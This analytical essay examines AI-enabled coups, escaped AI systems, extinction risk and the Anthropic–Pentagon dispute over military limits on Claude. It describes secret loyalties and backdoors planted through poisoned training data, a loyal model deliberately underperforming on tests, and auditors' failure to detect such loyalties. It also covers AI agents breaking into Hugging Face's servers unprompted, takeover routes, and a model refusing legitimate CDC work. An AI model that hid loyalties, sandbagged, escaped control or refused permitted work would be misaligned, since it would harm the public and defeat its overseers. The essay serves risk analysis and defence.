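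The Federation also describes how conventional and nuclear forces share some sensors and command posts, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. MAIM has a similar weakness. A cyberattack on a power plant could be an attempt to stop a training run, but if the plant also supplied a military headquarters, the targeted government might fear that a nuclear strike was coming.

### An AI system acting alone

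Besides governments that control their AI, Hendrycks and colleagues consider a system that somebody releases without safeguards or that escapes control. Such a system could steal money through cyberattacks (North Korea has stolen billions of dollars this way), copy itself to other data centres, blackmail people, and eventually take over robots. In an early experiment, an AI agent called ChaosGPT was instructed to cause harm. It had the intent but achieved nothing because it lacked the capability.

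RAND examined the most extreme outcome, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, one of its researchers, gives his own account in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team set aside its scepticism about AI and considered three ways a system might kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered pathogens, and geoengineering, here meaning deliberate damage to the climate.

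It concluded that human extinction would be possible but extremely difficult to cause, because there are so many people living in so many places. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers regarded pandemics as a bigger extinction threat than nuclear war or climate change. A war that killed most of humanity would still be a catastrophe.

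The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that AI could cause great devastation if somebody programs it to do so, it has enough access to critical systems, and it has the power to make decisions. The RAND team thought that to cause extinction, the system would also have to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and keep running after nobody was left to maintain it. Defenders can work on these requirements separately. For instance, they can keep AI out of launch systems without knowing its goals.

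The condition about intent may be too narrow, since nobody had programmed the agents that attacked Hugging Face to harm it. But a system with another aim would be unlikely to hunt down the last survivors unless it identified them as an obstacle.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that the study looks at the problem in the wrong order. A system that had already taken control of the world would face no organised resistance, so it would not need a sudden attack and could take as long as it liked. The objection is sound, and it makes taking control the decisive step. A system trying to take control by force would face the same delays as a state, and at first it would also need people to run its power stations and make its chips.

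People might lose control of AI systems without any use of force. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a gradual process in which companies and armies hand over one decision after another to AI systems, because those that refuse fall behind. Each step looks sensible at the time, but eventually the people nominally in charge can't switch the systems off without ruining their economy or leaving their country undefended.

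## Capture of armed forces: the report on AI-enabled coups

A government has to build or disable a great deal of military hardware to dominate other countries. A small group that wants to rule only its own country might avoid this, because the state already has an army. Until now, taking control of an army has meant winning over or intimidating many soldiers. If machines replace some of those soldiers, a group that controls the machines may need far fewer supporters.

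In an *AI-enabled coup*, a small group, or even one person, illegitimately seizes state power by relying on AI instead of human supporters. The main study of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that works on AI strategy. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen in an established democracy. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They accept that the AI systems of April 2025 were far below that level.

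### How coups succeed without AI

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed people who had taken part in coups. About half of the attempts failed. In one older view, a coup is like a battle, and the side with better tactics should win. In another, it is like an election among officers, who back the side they agree with.

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) explains that Singh rejects both views. Plotters and loyalists both want to govern the country afterwards, so they avoid a civil war and often give up when events turn against them. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their own politics had little to do with their choice. They protected themselves and their soldiers by joining the side they expected to win.

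Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player wants to do what the others are doing. Suppose an officer who ends up on the losing side suffers a loss L, and that helping plotters he dislikes costs him a smaller amount d. If he puts their chance of winning at p, he will join them when

p × L > (1 − p) × L + d

The left side is his expected loss if he opposes the coup, and the right side is his expected loss if he joins it. An officer with no preference joins once p passes 50%. If d is a fifth of L, he joins once p passes 60%. Even a fairly strong dislike therefore raises the threshold by only ten percentage points, and plotters can get him past it by changing what he expects to happen, without changing his opinion of them.

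Singh calls this "making a fact". Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that they have won, without trying to justify the coup. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson recounts another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone in the room supports the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others are already part of it.

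For the same reason, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry out a coup. Davidson imagines a tenth of the army seizing the main buildings and the airwaves. Most of the other soldiers may prefer the old government, but they don't know that their colleagues agree, and asking around is dangerous. Defenders can use the same method. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were elderly, isolated and losing their troops. The plotters began to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off an attack on parliament, and the coup soon collapsed.

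Orbach thinks Singh underrates belief and relies too much on Ghana, which supplied seven of his eight detailed cases. The July 1944 plot against Hitler failed once it was clear that he had survived, because both sides in the German army assumed that soldiers would not turn against him while he lived. Some generals sympathized with a 1936 revolt in Tokyo until the emperor ordered the army to crush it. In 2016, Turkish plotters took over a television station, but the president addressed the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites Ghana in 1967, a case from Singh's own book. Plotters there controlled the messages that reached senior officers, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them.

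Undecided officers seem to coordinate around the side they expect to win, but a core of committed officers can still stop a coup. Automation could weaken both effects. A military robot need not act on predictions about which side will win, and whether it resists a coup depends on the people who train it.

Mature democracies have rarely had military coups, because soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Elected leaders have had more success by gradually using their office to weaken the courts and the legislature until nothing can check them. Davidson cites Venezuela as a completed case and Hungary as a recent example of a country moving in that direction.

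### Three ways to need fewer people

Forethought identifies three developments that could make a coup easier. The first is *singular loyalty*, in which AI systems openly prioritize one leader's orders. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the leader without settling which takes priority.

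Existing military systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for obeying the law. If the operators were removed and the systems still followed every instruction, the army would obey illegal orders. It is hard to say what should replace unconditional obedience, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal, and a machine may not have the facts to judge.

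The second development is a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve one person or group. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to benefit. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, its chief executive could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. Such models might eventually design the army's weapons, and even a careful inspection before purchase could come several generations after the loyalty was introduced. In 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might talk, but automated research would remove the need for most of those people.

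The third is exclusive access, meaning a few people can use much better AI than everyone else. Rising costs may leave only one or two leading developers, which are unlikely to sell their most dangerous systems to the public. Within a company, the chief executive might demand unmonitored access, citing security or productivity, while AI replaces the employees who also had access. A government that merged the leading projects into one could give a handful of officials the same exclusive access.

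These three developments reinforce one another. A chief executive with exclusive access to the best research systems could build secret loyalties into AI models that auditors with weaker tools can't find. A secretly loyal model could also do badly on tests on his instructions, which would hide how far ahead he was. So an analyst should not estimate the three separately and multiply them, for the reason Cox gave about threat and vulnerability.

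### Five paths to power

The paths differ mainly in who could use them and in what has to be in place first.

| Path | Who is best placed | What must already be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to automated forces | A head of state or senior commander | Autonomous weapons in wide use that put one person's orders first |
| Hidden loyalties in military systems | An executive of a leading AI company, or possibly an official, a senior employee or a foreign state | Autonomous weapons that compromised AI systems designed or control |
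| Seizure by hacking | Officials or executives whose AI is far better at hacking than the defenders' | Autonomous weapons in wide use, especially if they share flaws |
| Self-built forces | An executive with huge industrial resources, or a leader who can abuse military procurement | Factories and robots that can make weapons with hardly any human workers |
| Erosion of checks | An elected leader | AI in government offices, or much better political advice than opponents have |

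On the first path, a president can argue in public that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, and defeat opponents of the plan one at a time. This takes no technical trick or brilliant strategic advice. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army loyal to the president would violate the intention of the American Constitution, but he was not confident that the text forbids it. Such a president would probably begin with something milder than a massacre. He could ignore a court ruling, send robots to clear the protest that followed, and wait for everyone to realise that nobody could stop him.

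A company executive would have to build the loyalty into a model secretly, and somebody who kept a copy might find it years later with a better test. Davidson also expects an automated military to contain hundreds of specialised systems, with contractors and security staff reviewing the designs, so loyalty in one general model might not carry over to the weapons. But the executive would not need to control all of them. Davidson thinks it would be enough for a coup if 10% of the forces were secretly loyal and the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Machines cautiously designed to stand aside when the law is unclear would then have the same effect as Singh's undecided officers.

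Self-built forces are the exception, since the plotter doesn't need the state's army. In Forethought's scenario, a company replaces its workers with AI and becomes an industrial giant. When the government tries to break it up, the company's chief executive orders its robots to make small drones that can overpower officials. In the past, building a private army took so many workers that somebody would have reported it. The production delays that limit a state in a race for dominance would also limit a company, though seizing one capital might take a much smaller force.

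The last path works without any military AI. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let a leader watch far more people and enforce minor laws against opponents. It could also replace officials who might refuse an order or tell a journalist. If most of the state's revenue came from taxes on AI companies, its leader, like some rulers of oil-rich countries, would have less reason to keep citizens prosperous.

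AI could also help with an old-fashioned military coup. If most officers came to rely on a single AI adviser, whoever controlled it could tell them all at once that the army supports the coup and that resistance is pointless. This would serve the same purpose as Singh's radio broadcast but be more persuasive, because each officer would hear it in private from a source he normally trusts.

### Twenty commanders and twenty copies

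Soldiers and officials who refuse illegal orders have been an important check on leaders. If an order to arrest the legislature must go through 20 commanders, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is about 12% (0.9^20). If 20 copies of one AI model replace the commanders, each copy may also have a 10% chance of refusing, but if they all make the same decision, the order gets through 90% of the time.

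Human commanders watch one another, so their decisions aren't fully independent. If each expects the rest to obey, all of them may obey, so 12% is probably too low. But one commander's public refusal can change what the others expect, whereas identical copies of an AI system may all make the same choice without communicating.

The correlation can also protect a country. Suppose now that each commander has a 90% chance of refusing, and that a plotter needs any three of the 20. If the commanders are humans who decide independently, there is a 32% chance that at least three will agree. If they are copies of one AI model and share one decision, the chance is 10%. A plotter can search a human army for its few disloyal officers, but searching won't help if every unit runs the same model and that model refuses.

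That protection works only if the model refuses no matter how the plotter phrases the order. Forethought warns that leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade military systems to help them. If each of 100 justifications had an independent 1% chance of working, there would be a 63% chance that at least one worked. A plotter with a private copy of the model could test them all unobserved, then send the successful one to every unit. Approaching human officers is riskier because any officer who refuses could report the plot.

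### Taking over defended systems

On the hacking path, a group would seize some military systems and disable others. AISI's 32-step network-attack range, a simulated network for testing models, helps test one part of this, whether a model can carry out a long attack without people doing the difficult parts. Over that many steps, a small improvement in reliability greatly raises the chance of finishing. A model with a 95% chance of completing each step will finish all 32 only 19% of the time, but at 98% per step it will finish 52% of the time.

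A good score on the range would still be weak evidence that an attack on an army would succeed. A clumsy attack on a simulated network has no consequences unless the testers add defenders who respond to it. If defenders have a 3% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each step, it will get through all 32 steps without being stopped only 38% of the time. Combined with 98% reliability at each step, that reduces the chance of success from 52% to about 20%. Military systems may also be separate from other networks, and the plotters would have to keep control after people realised what had happened.

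The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can break into a real company's servers without instructions. But it took days, and the company shut them out. A coup by hacking would require controlling many systems at once. If an attacker had a 20% chance of breaking into each of ten independent systems, the chance of breaking into all ten would be about one in ten million. If the same flaw opened all ten, the chance would be 20%. Forethought warns that AI from a single project might design most military systems and, if rushed, might reuse much of the same software in them. The chance of such a coup therefore depends heavily on whether the weapons have a common origin.

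### Searching for a hidden loyalty

Research on detecting secret loyalties has advanced quickly since 2025. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models to favour a particular politician. The models encouraged users who already held extreme views to act on them, even through violence, when doing so would help the politician. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

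The models misbehaved in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger the loyalty, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty with "black-box" methods, which use only what a model writes. They questioned the model directly, wrote the start of its answers, or had it continue a conversation alone. They collected 30 responses for each combination of method, model and level of auditor knowledge.

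| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any method and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also the situation that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the situation | 17% |

Knowing who would benefit helped a little, but knowing when the loyalty would appear did not help. An auditor could therefore start with actors, as threat assessments usually do, and test a model against a list of people who might want its loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, similarly argues that a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary, which gives defenders something to look for that accidental misalignment does not.

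False alarms would be a problem with a long list. An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the situation drew loyal-looking behaviour from the smallest trained model in 40% of its attempts, and from the untrained version in 70%. In a separate check of the medium-sized model, the detection rate was 18% for the right politician and 4 to 8% for four others, which is a real difference but would not be enough to accuse anyone.

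Inspecting the training data worked better. A second AI system rated samples of the training conversations for suspicious content and could identify poisoned examples even when they were a small part of the data. It raised more false alarms as their share fell. At the lowest share, 3.125%, a random sample of 100 conversations contains about three poisoned ones and has a 4% chance of containing none.

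An attacker may need to poison a much smaller share of the training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple hidden trigger in models of various sizes. If those 250 were hidden among a billion documents, a random sample of one million would have only about a one in five chance of including any of them, so auditors would have to check the whole collection. Data checks also protect better against an outsider or a junior employee than against a chief executive, who can decide which data the auditors see.

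Auditors who can look inside a model may do better. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked other teams, who did not know the aim, to investigate. Lamerton and Roger report that tools for reading the model's internal states could recover the aim, while questioning the model failed. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models for practising such audits. The models cover 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and do not disclose them when asked.

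All these models are much simpler than the ones Forethought fears. Lamerton and Roger's models gave bad encouragement in conversation, but did not plan or wait for an opportunity. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts loyalties by how widely they activate and how freely the model chooses what to do. The most dangerous kind would use its own judgement about both when to act and what to do. Banerjee and Aarne say that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for a master in this way, although the persistence and coordination of the agents in July make the point about agency less reassuring.

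The position paper also reports that one deployed model regularly looked up a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Users had no reason to expect that one person's opinions had influenced the answers they got. This behavior falls far short of obeying someone's orders, and it doesn't prove that anyone intended it.

### Slow armies, armed rivals and disobedient machines

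Armies replace equipment slowly, and generals have reason to distrust a weapon that might turn on them, but spending on military AI can grow quickly. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Those contracts include intelligence analysis, logistics and planning, so the total is weak evidence of how soon robots will replace soldiers.

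Forethought replies that partial automation may be enough, since a few battalions have been enough before. But in Singh's account, a few battalions succeed partly because other officers take them as a sign that the army has changed sides. Robots that obey whoever controls them are not evidence of that, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. Human soldiers who saw the robots outside parliament might still conclude that their colleagues were loyal, and resist. The plotters would then have to win by force or create a false impression of support another way, such as through the AI adviser that officers trust.

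Rivals with their own AI could use it to expose or defend against a coup that relies on clever strategy, which is why Forethought worries so much about exclusive access. Their AI is less protection once automated forces obey one leader. Davidson points out that opponents with an equally good model can ask it for advice, but they can't install it in robots that the government controls or give it an official's legal powers.

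A third objection is that a misaligned system might keep the power it had seized. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that this should especially frighten a company executive. An executive who can train a model to hide one loyalty has reason to wonder whether it is hiding another. Even an executive who is 95% confident in the model would be risking a comfortable life by accepting a 1 in 20 chance that an AI system takes over the world.

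Davidson was not convinced, because an executive might have private tests that the model had never learned to pass, and might already have accepted a similar risk by releasing the model. He conceded that fear of misalignment would discourage a plotter from pushing AI into the army faster than competitors do. But it would not deter a leader who wrongly trusted the system, who could overthrow the government and later lose power to the system.

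Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% and called the figure "very made up". He roughly assumed that some conditions are likely and that two others have about a 40% chance each, which gives 16%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher because companies and presidents offer separate routes to a coup. The estimate is useful mainly for showing that he doubts whether an executive would do something so extreme before others put checks in place, and whether the technical plan would work. He thinks countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, are at much greater risk because their leaders have removed many of the obstacles.

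### Safeguards and who could remove them

Forethought would divide control of autonomous weapons to protect against orders from a single leader. Separate officers could each command a small group of weapons, or large groups could act only after several officials approved, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Governments might also forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on their own citizens. These measures are meant to restore the check that automation removes, which is that people can independently refuse orders.

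Developers would train their models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. They would test those refusals widely, because some steps towards a coup look like lobbying or ordinary security work. They would also keep records of use, since a pattern may show up only over many sessions.

Laws can be unclear or unjust, however. Filan worries about locking them in too firmly, and points out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. An army of machines that always enforced current law might prevent a justified rebellion as well as a coup. One alternative is to have the machines predict how judges acting in good faith would rule, but somebody would still have to define good faith. Forethought recommends testing the rules and the models on a huge number of difficult cases before a crisis.

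Forethought wants independent auditors to see the training data, the code and the model's internal workings so that they can check for secret loyalties. It also wants different teams to handle different stages of development, several people to review each change, and controls that even the chief executive can't bypass. A digital fingerprint, taken when training ends and stored in several places, would show whether anybody had altered the model later, but not whether it already had a secret loyalty when training ended.

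Buying from several companies adds another check. Davidson suggests that one company's model could control a robot while another's could shut it down. If each model had an independent 10% chance of being compromised by the same plotter, the chance that both were compromised would be 1%. If the same AI project had helped build both, that chance could be as high as 10%.

Forethought also recommends a simple off-switch that does not depend on the model's judgement. It would help against weapons being used in a coup, but plotters with a few loyal units could also use it to disable everyone else's weapons. Control of the switch therefore needs to be divided too.

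Preventing exclusive access to AI conflicts with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Forethought's compromise is to share strategic advice widely, give hacking tools first to the people who protect important systems, and restrict weapons research while letting several branches of government oversee it. To prevent exclusive access, it also opposes merging AI development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other dangers. A single project might guard its models better against thieves, but outsiders would have no comparable system to check it with.

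A leader seeking absolute power could try to remove any of these safeguards. Forethought answers that many people seize power only when they see an easy opportunity, so even removable obstacles would prevent some attempts. It also places some hope in contracts, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. Contracts would help only if the supplier can hold out when the government objects, which was at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

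## Control of the model: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of its model Claude. The limits prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut it off from federal business, and the two sides have been in court since March.

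### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on partner companies' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, for example, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

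In autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

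Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
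|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth forbids all military contractors to do any business with Anthropic |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California. It challenges the designation under the other statute in Washington |
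| 26 March | Judge Lin temporarily blocks the February orders and one designation |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation by two votes to one |

Hegseth's order of 27 February went far beyond the statute he relied on, because it covered business that had nothing to do with the military. Anthropic feared losing 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times that, so a smaller developer in the same position might well have signed.

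### Five kinds of control

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, but Anthropic had only some forms of control over the model.

| Kind of control | What the holder can do | Who held it for Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Shape what it does well, what it refuses and possibly what it hides | Anthropic |
| Holding the weights in use | Run the model, test it, or replace it | The department and its contractors, including cloud companies |
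| Setting terms of use | Define which uses the contract allows | Both sides, by agreement |
| Giving orders | Put the model to work on a particular task | The department's users |
| Switching it off | Stop a copy that is already running | The department and its contractors |

Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude Gov after delivering it, which nobody disputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic also could not see what officials asked the model. A monitoring tool gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool could not block anything. To change the model, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the department and the cloud companies tested before approving it for use.

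The terms of use were therefore only a promise. If an official had used Claude Gov to track Americans, Anthropic would probably never have found out. The promise could still have had some effect, because a government lawyer could cite it, a contractor might refuse to break it, and a whistleblower would have a clear breach to report. None of this would have stopped a leader determined to ignore the contract.

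Anthropic had more power over future models than over the one already in use, because it could refuse to supply the next version. While AI is improving quickly, an army stuck with an old model may soon fall behind. Refusing would therefore act as a slow veto, but only if no other developer had a comparable model to sell.

### A government with an unrestricted model

In one of the two threat models in this dispute, the actor is a government, or a few officials in it, trying to stay in power or silence opponents. To do this through surveillance, they have to collect data on citizens, combine it, pick out the people who matter, and put pressure on them.

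As Amodei notes, the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. The bottleneck has been the labour needed to make sense of them. If an analyst needs eight hours to assemble a file on one person, files on 250 million adults would take a million analysts a year of full-time work. If a model could produce each file for a dollar, all of them would cost $250 million, and the government would not have to recruit a million people, any of whom might tell a journalist about the work.

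Each of these steps might be legal, so a clause that permits "all lawful uses" would not prevent them. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules when surveillance on this scale was impractical. The government also decides first what is lawful, often in secret, and a court can correct it only if somebody learns of the programme and sues. Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

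Autonomous weapons remove a different bottleneck, the soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. Amodei's first argument against using Claude in them is that current models are too unreliable and would endanger troops and civilians. This argument will weaken if the models improve, and he accepts that fully autonomous weapons may prove vital to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but says it did not accept. His second argument is that such weapons lack the judgement of professional soldiers and need oversight that does not yet exist. Greater reliability would not solve that problem, and it would also make the weapons carry out unlawful orders more reliably.

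Defenders of the Pentagon's position can reply that the United States already has protections that don't depend on a supplier's ethics. The Constitution limits searches, statutes restrict domestic spying and the use of troops at home, and Congress and the courts can intervene. A government willing to defy them is unlikely to obey a usage policy, and it could buy a model from another company. Demanding unrestricted access is also weak evidence of a plan to abuse it, because a military has ordinary reasons not to negotiate with each supplier about each use.

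That is a good argument against relying on contracts to stop a coup. It is weaker for surveillance that is legal only because the law is out of date, because Anthropic's clause may have been the only rule against it.

### A company with a veto

In the Pentagon's threat model, the actor is an AI company whose executives want to impose their own moral, political or commercial views. The company's AI model becomes part of military planning, and officers gradually lose the ability to work without it. Then, during a crisis, the company objects to a lawful operation or the AI model refuses to help.

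Under Secretary Emil Michael made the official case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. The government argued instead that Anthropic could secretly build its moral and policy judgements into a model beforehand.

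This narrower claim is harder to dismiss because the department evaluates a model by giving it realistic prompts and examining the answers, and Lamerton and Roger's experiments showed that such tests can easily miss a hidden loyalty. If Anthropic trained a model to give poor advice in one rare kind of operation, the model might pass every evaluation.

Michael also said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either limit. Suppose a swarm of drones is approaching a ship, a defensive system has to fire within seconds, and the crew's lawyers think the system might count as lethal autonomous warfare. The crew would have no time to call Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't technically stop them from firing, but officers who expect a legal dispute may hesitate or leave the system switched off beforehand.

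Another argument, from democracy, is that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses. If Anthropic may forbid domestic surveillance, another supplier could forbid the defence of a particular ally to please a foreign customer. Forethought lists the heads of leading AI companies among the most likely coup plotters, so nobody who takes that danger seriously can treat a company's control as a safeguard in itself.

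The main weakness of this threat model is that it applies equally to every developer. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Judge Lin found that the only factor the government named as unique to Anthropic was a lack of trust. But a company planning sabotage would have good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. By the government's own account, signing would not have removed the risk of hidden changes. The worry therefore supports inspecting how every supplier trains its models, but it is a poor reason to ban Anthropic, which stated its objections openly.

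The government's conduct also suggests that it did not really fear sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a revised contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

The strength of a company's veto also depends on its position in the market. While several developers sell comparable models, one company's refusal causes the Pentagon some delay and expense. If one developer were far ahead, its refusal could deny the armed forces a decisive capability, and the Pentagon's argument would be much stronger.

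### One set of facts, two definitions of threat

The two courts worked from largely the same record. They reached different results partly because the statutes define a supply chain risk differently.

A 2010 law addresses the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but it could not organise a boycott of the company.

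The D.C. Circuit considered the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers interference by "any person". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could restrict military operations, even if Anthropic could not change the model afterwards, and that the Act does not require hostile intent. The majority also disagreed with Judge Lin about the government's motive. It thought the designation was a response to the rejected contract term, not to Anthropic's public statements. The dissenting judge thought that this law also requires malicious intent.

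In the terms of Singer's formula, the statute Judge Lin applied requires both capability and intent, while the D.C. Circuit's reading requires only capability. That reading has a practical basis, because a soldier whose software won't work is in the same danger whether the developer was hostile or merely cautious. But judging by capability alone could let the Pentagon apply the label to almost any developer it disagrees with, since anyone who trains a model can shape what it refuses. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* makes a similar point about domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

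There is fairly little evidence that Anthropic would obstruct anyone. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two incidents that persuaded the majority. In one, Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. Judge Lin's order describes what appears to be the same case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. The incident shows that safeguards meant for the public can hinder legitimate work, but it is weak evidence of how a model built for national security would behave.

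In the other incident, the majority understood Anthropic to have claimed that a potential military operation would violate its terms. In the record before Judge Lin, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software supplier, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The majority also gave weight to the theoretical possibility of Anthropic pushing out updates. Judge Lin had found that each new version of Claude needs fresh testing and approval, which makes a sudden change during a battle very unlikely.

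Both rulings are in effect, which has caused some confusion. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that Michael insisted after Judge Lin's August ruling that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk. Her permanent injunction still blocks the February orders and the designation under the 2010 law, so other federal agencies may use Claude. Michael was right about the designation under the other law, which her court had not reviewed and which lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts.

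Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

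Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations support a rehearing. They argue that Hegseth announced his conclusion four days before completing the formal determination and found his reasons afterwards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also fear companies will stop setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. That fear is reasonable given how much Anthropic could lose.

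### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised the same concerns as Anthropic. Under his January order, a developer that wants a new Pentagon contract must accept "any lawful use" or get an exception.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, reportedly including a "safety layer". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying about their agreement. His opinion deserves some caution because OpenAI was a rival and had just won the work.

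The value of a layer of filters depends on who runs it. If OpenAI operates filters that can block a request, it has more practical control than Anthropic had through a clause it couldn't enforce. If the Pentagon can change the filters or turn them off, they protect against accidents and careless users but not against an official who wants to misuse the model.

### Rules that would bind every supplier

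Anthropic's limits no longer apply wherever the Pentagon replaces Claude with another model. Rules that apply to the government whichever model it buys therefore give citizens more lasting protection.

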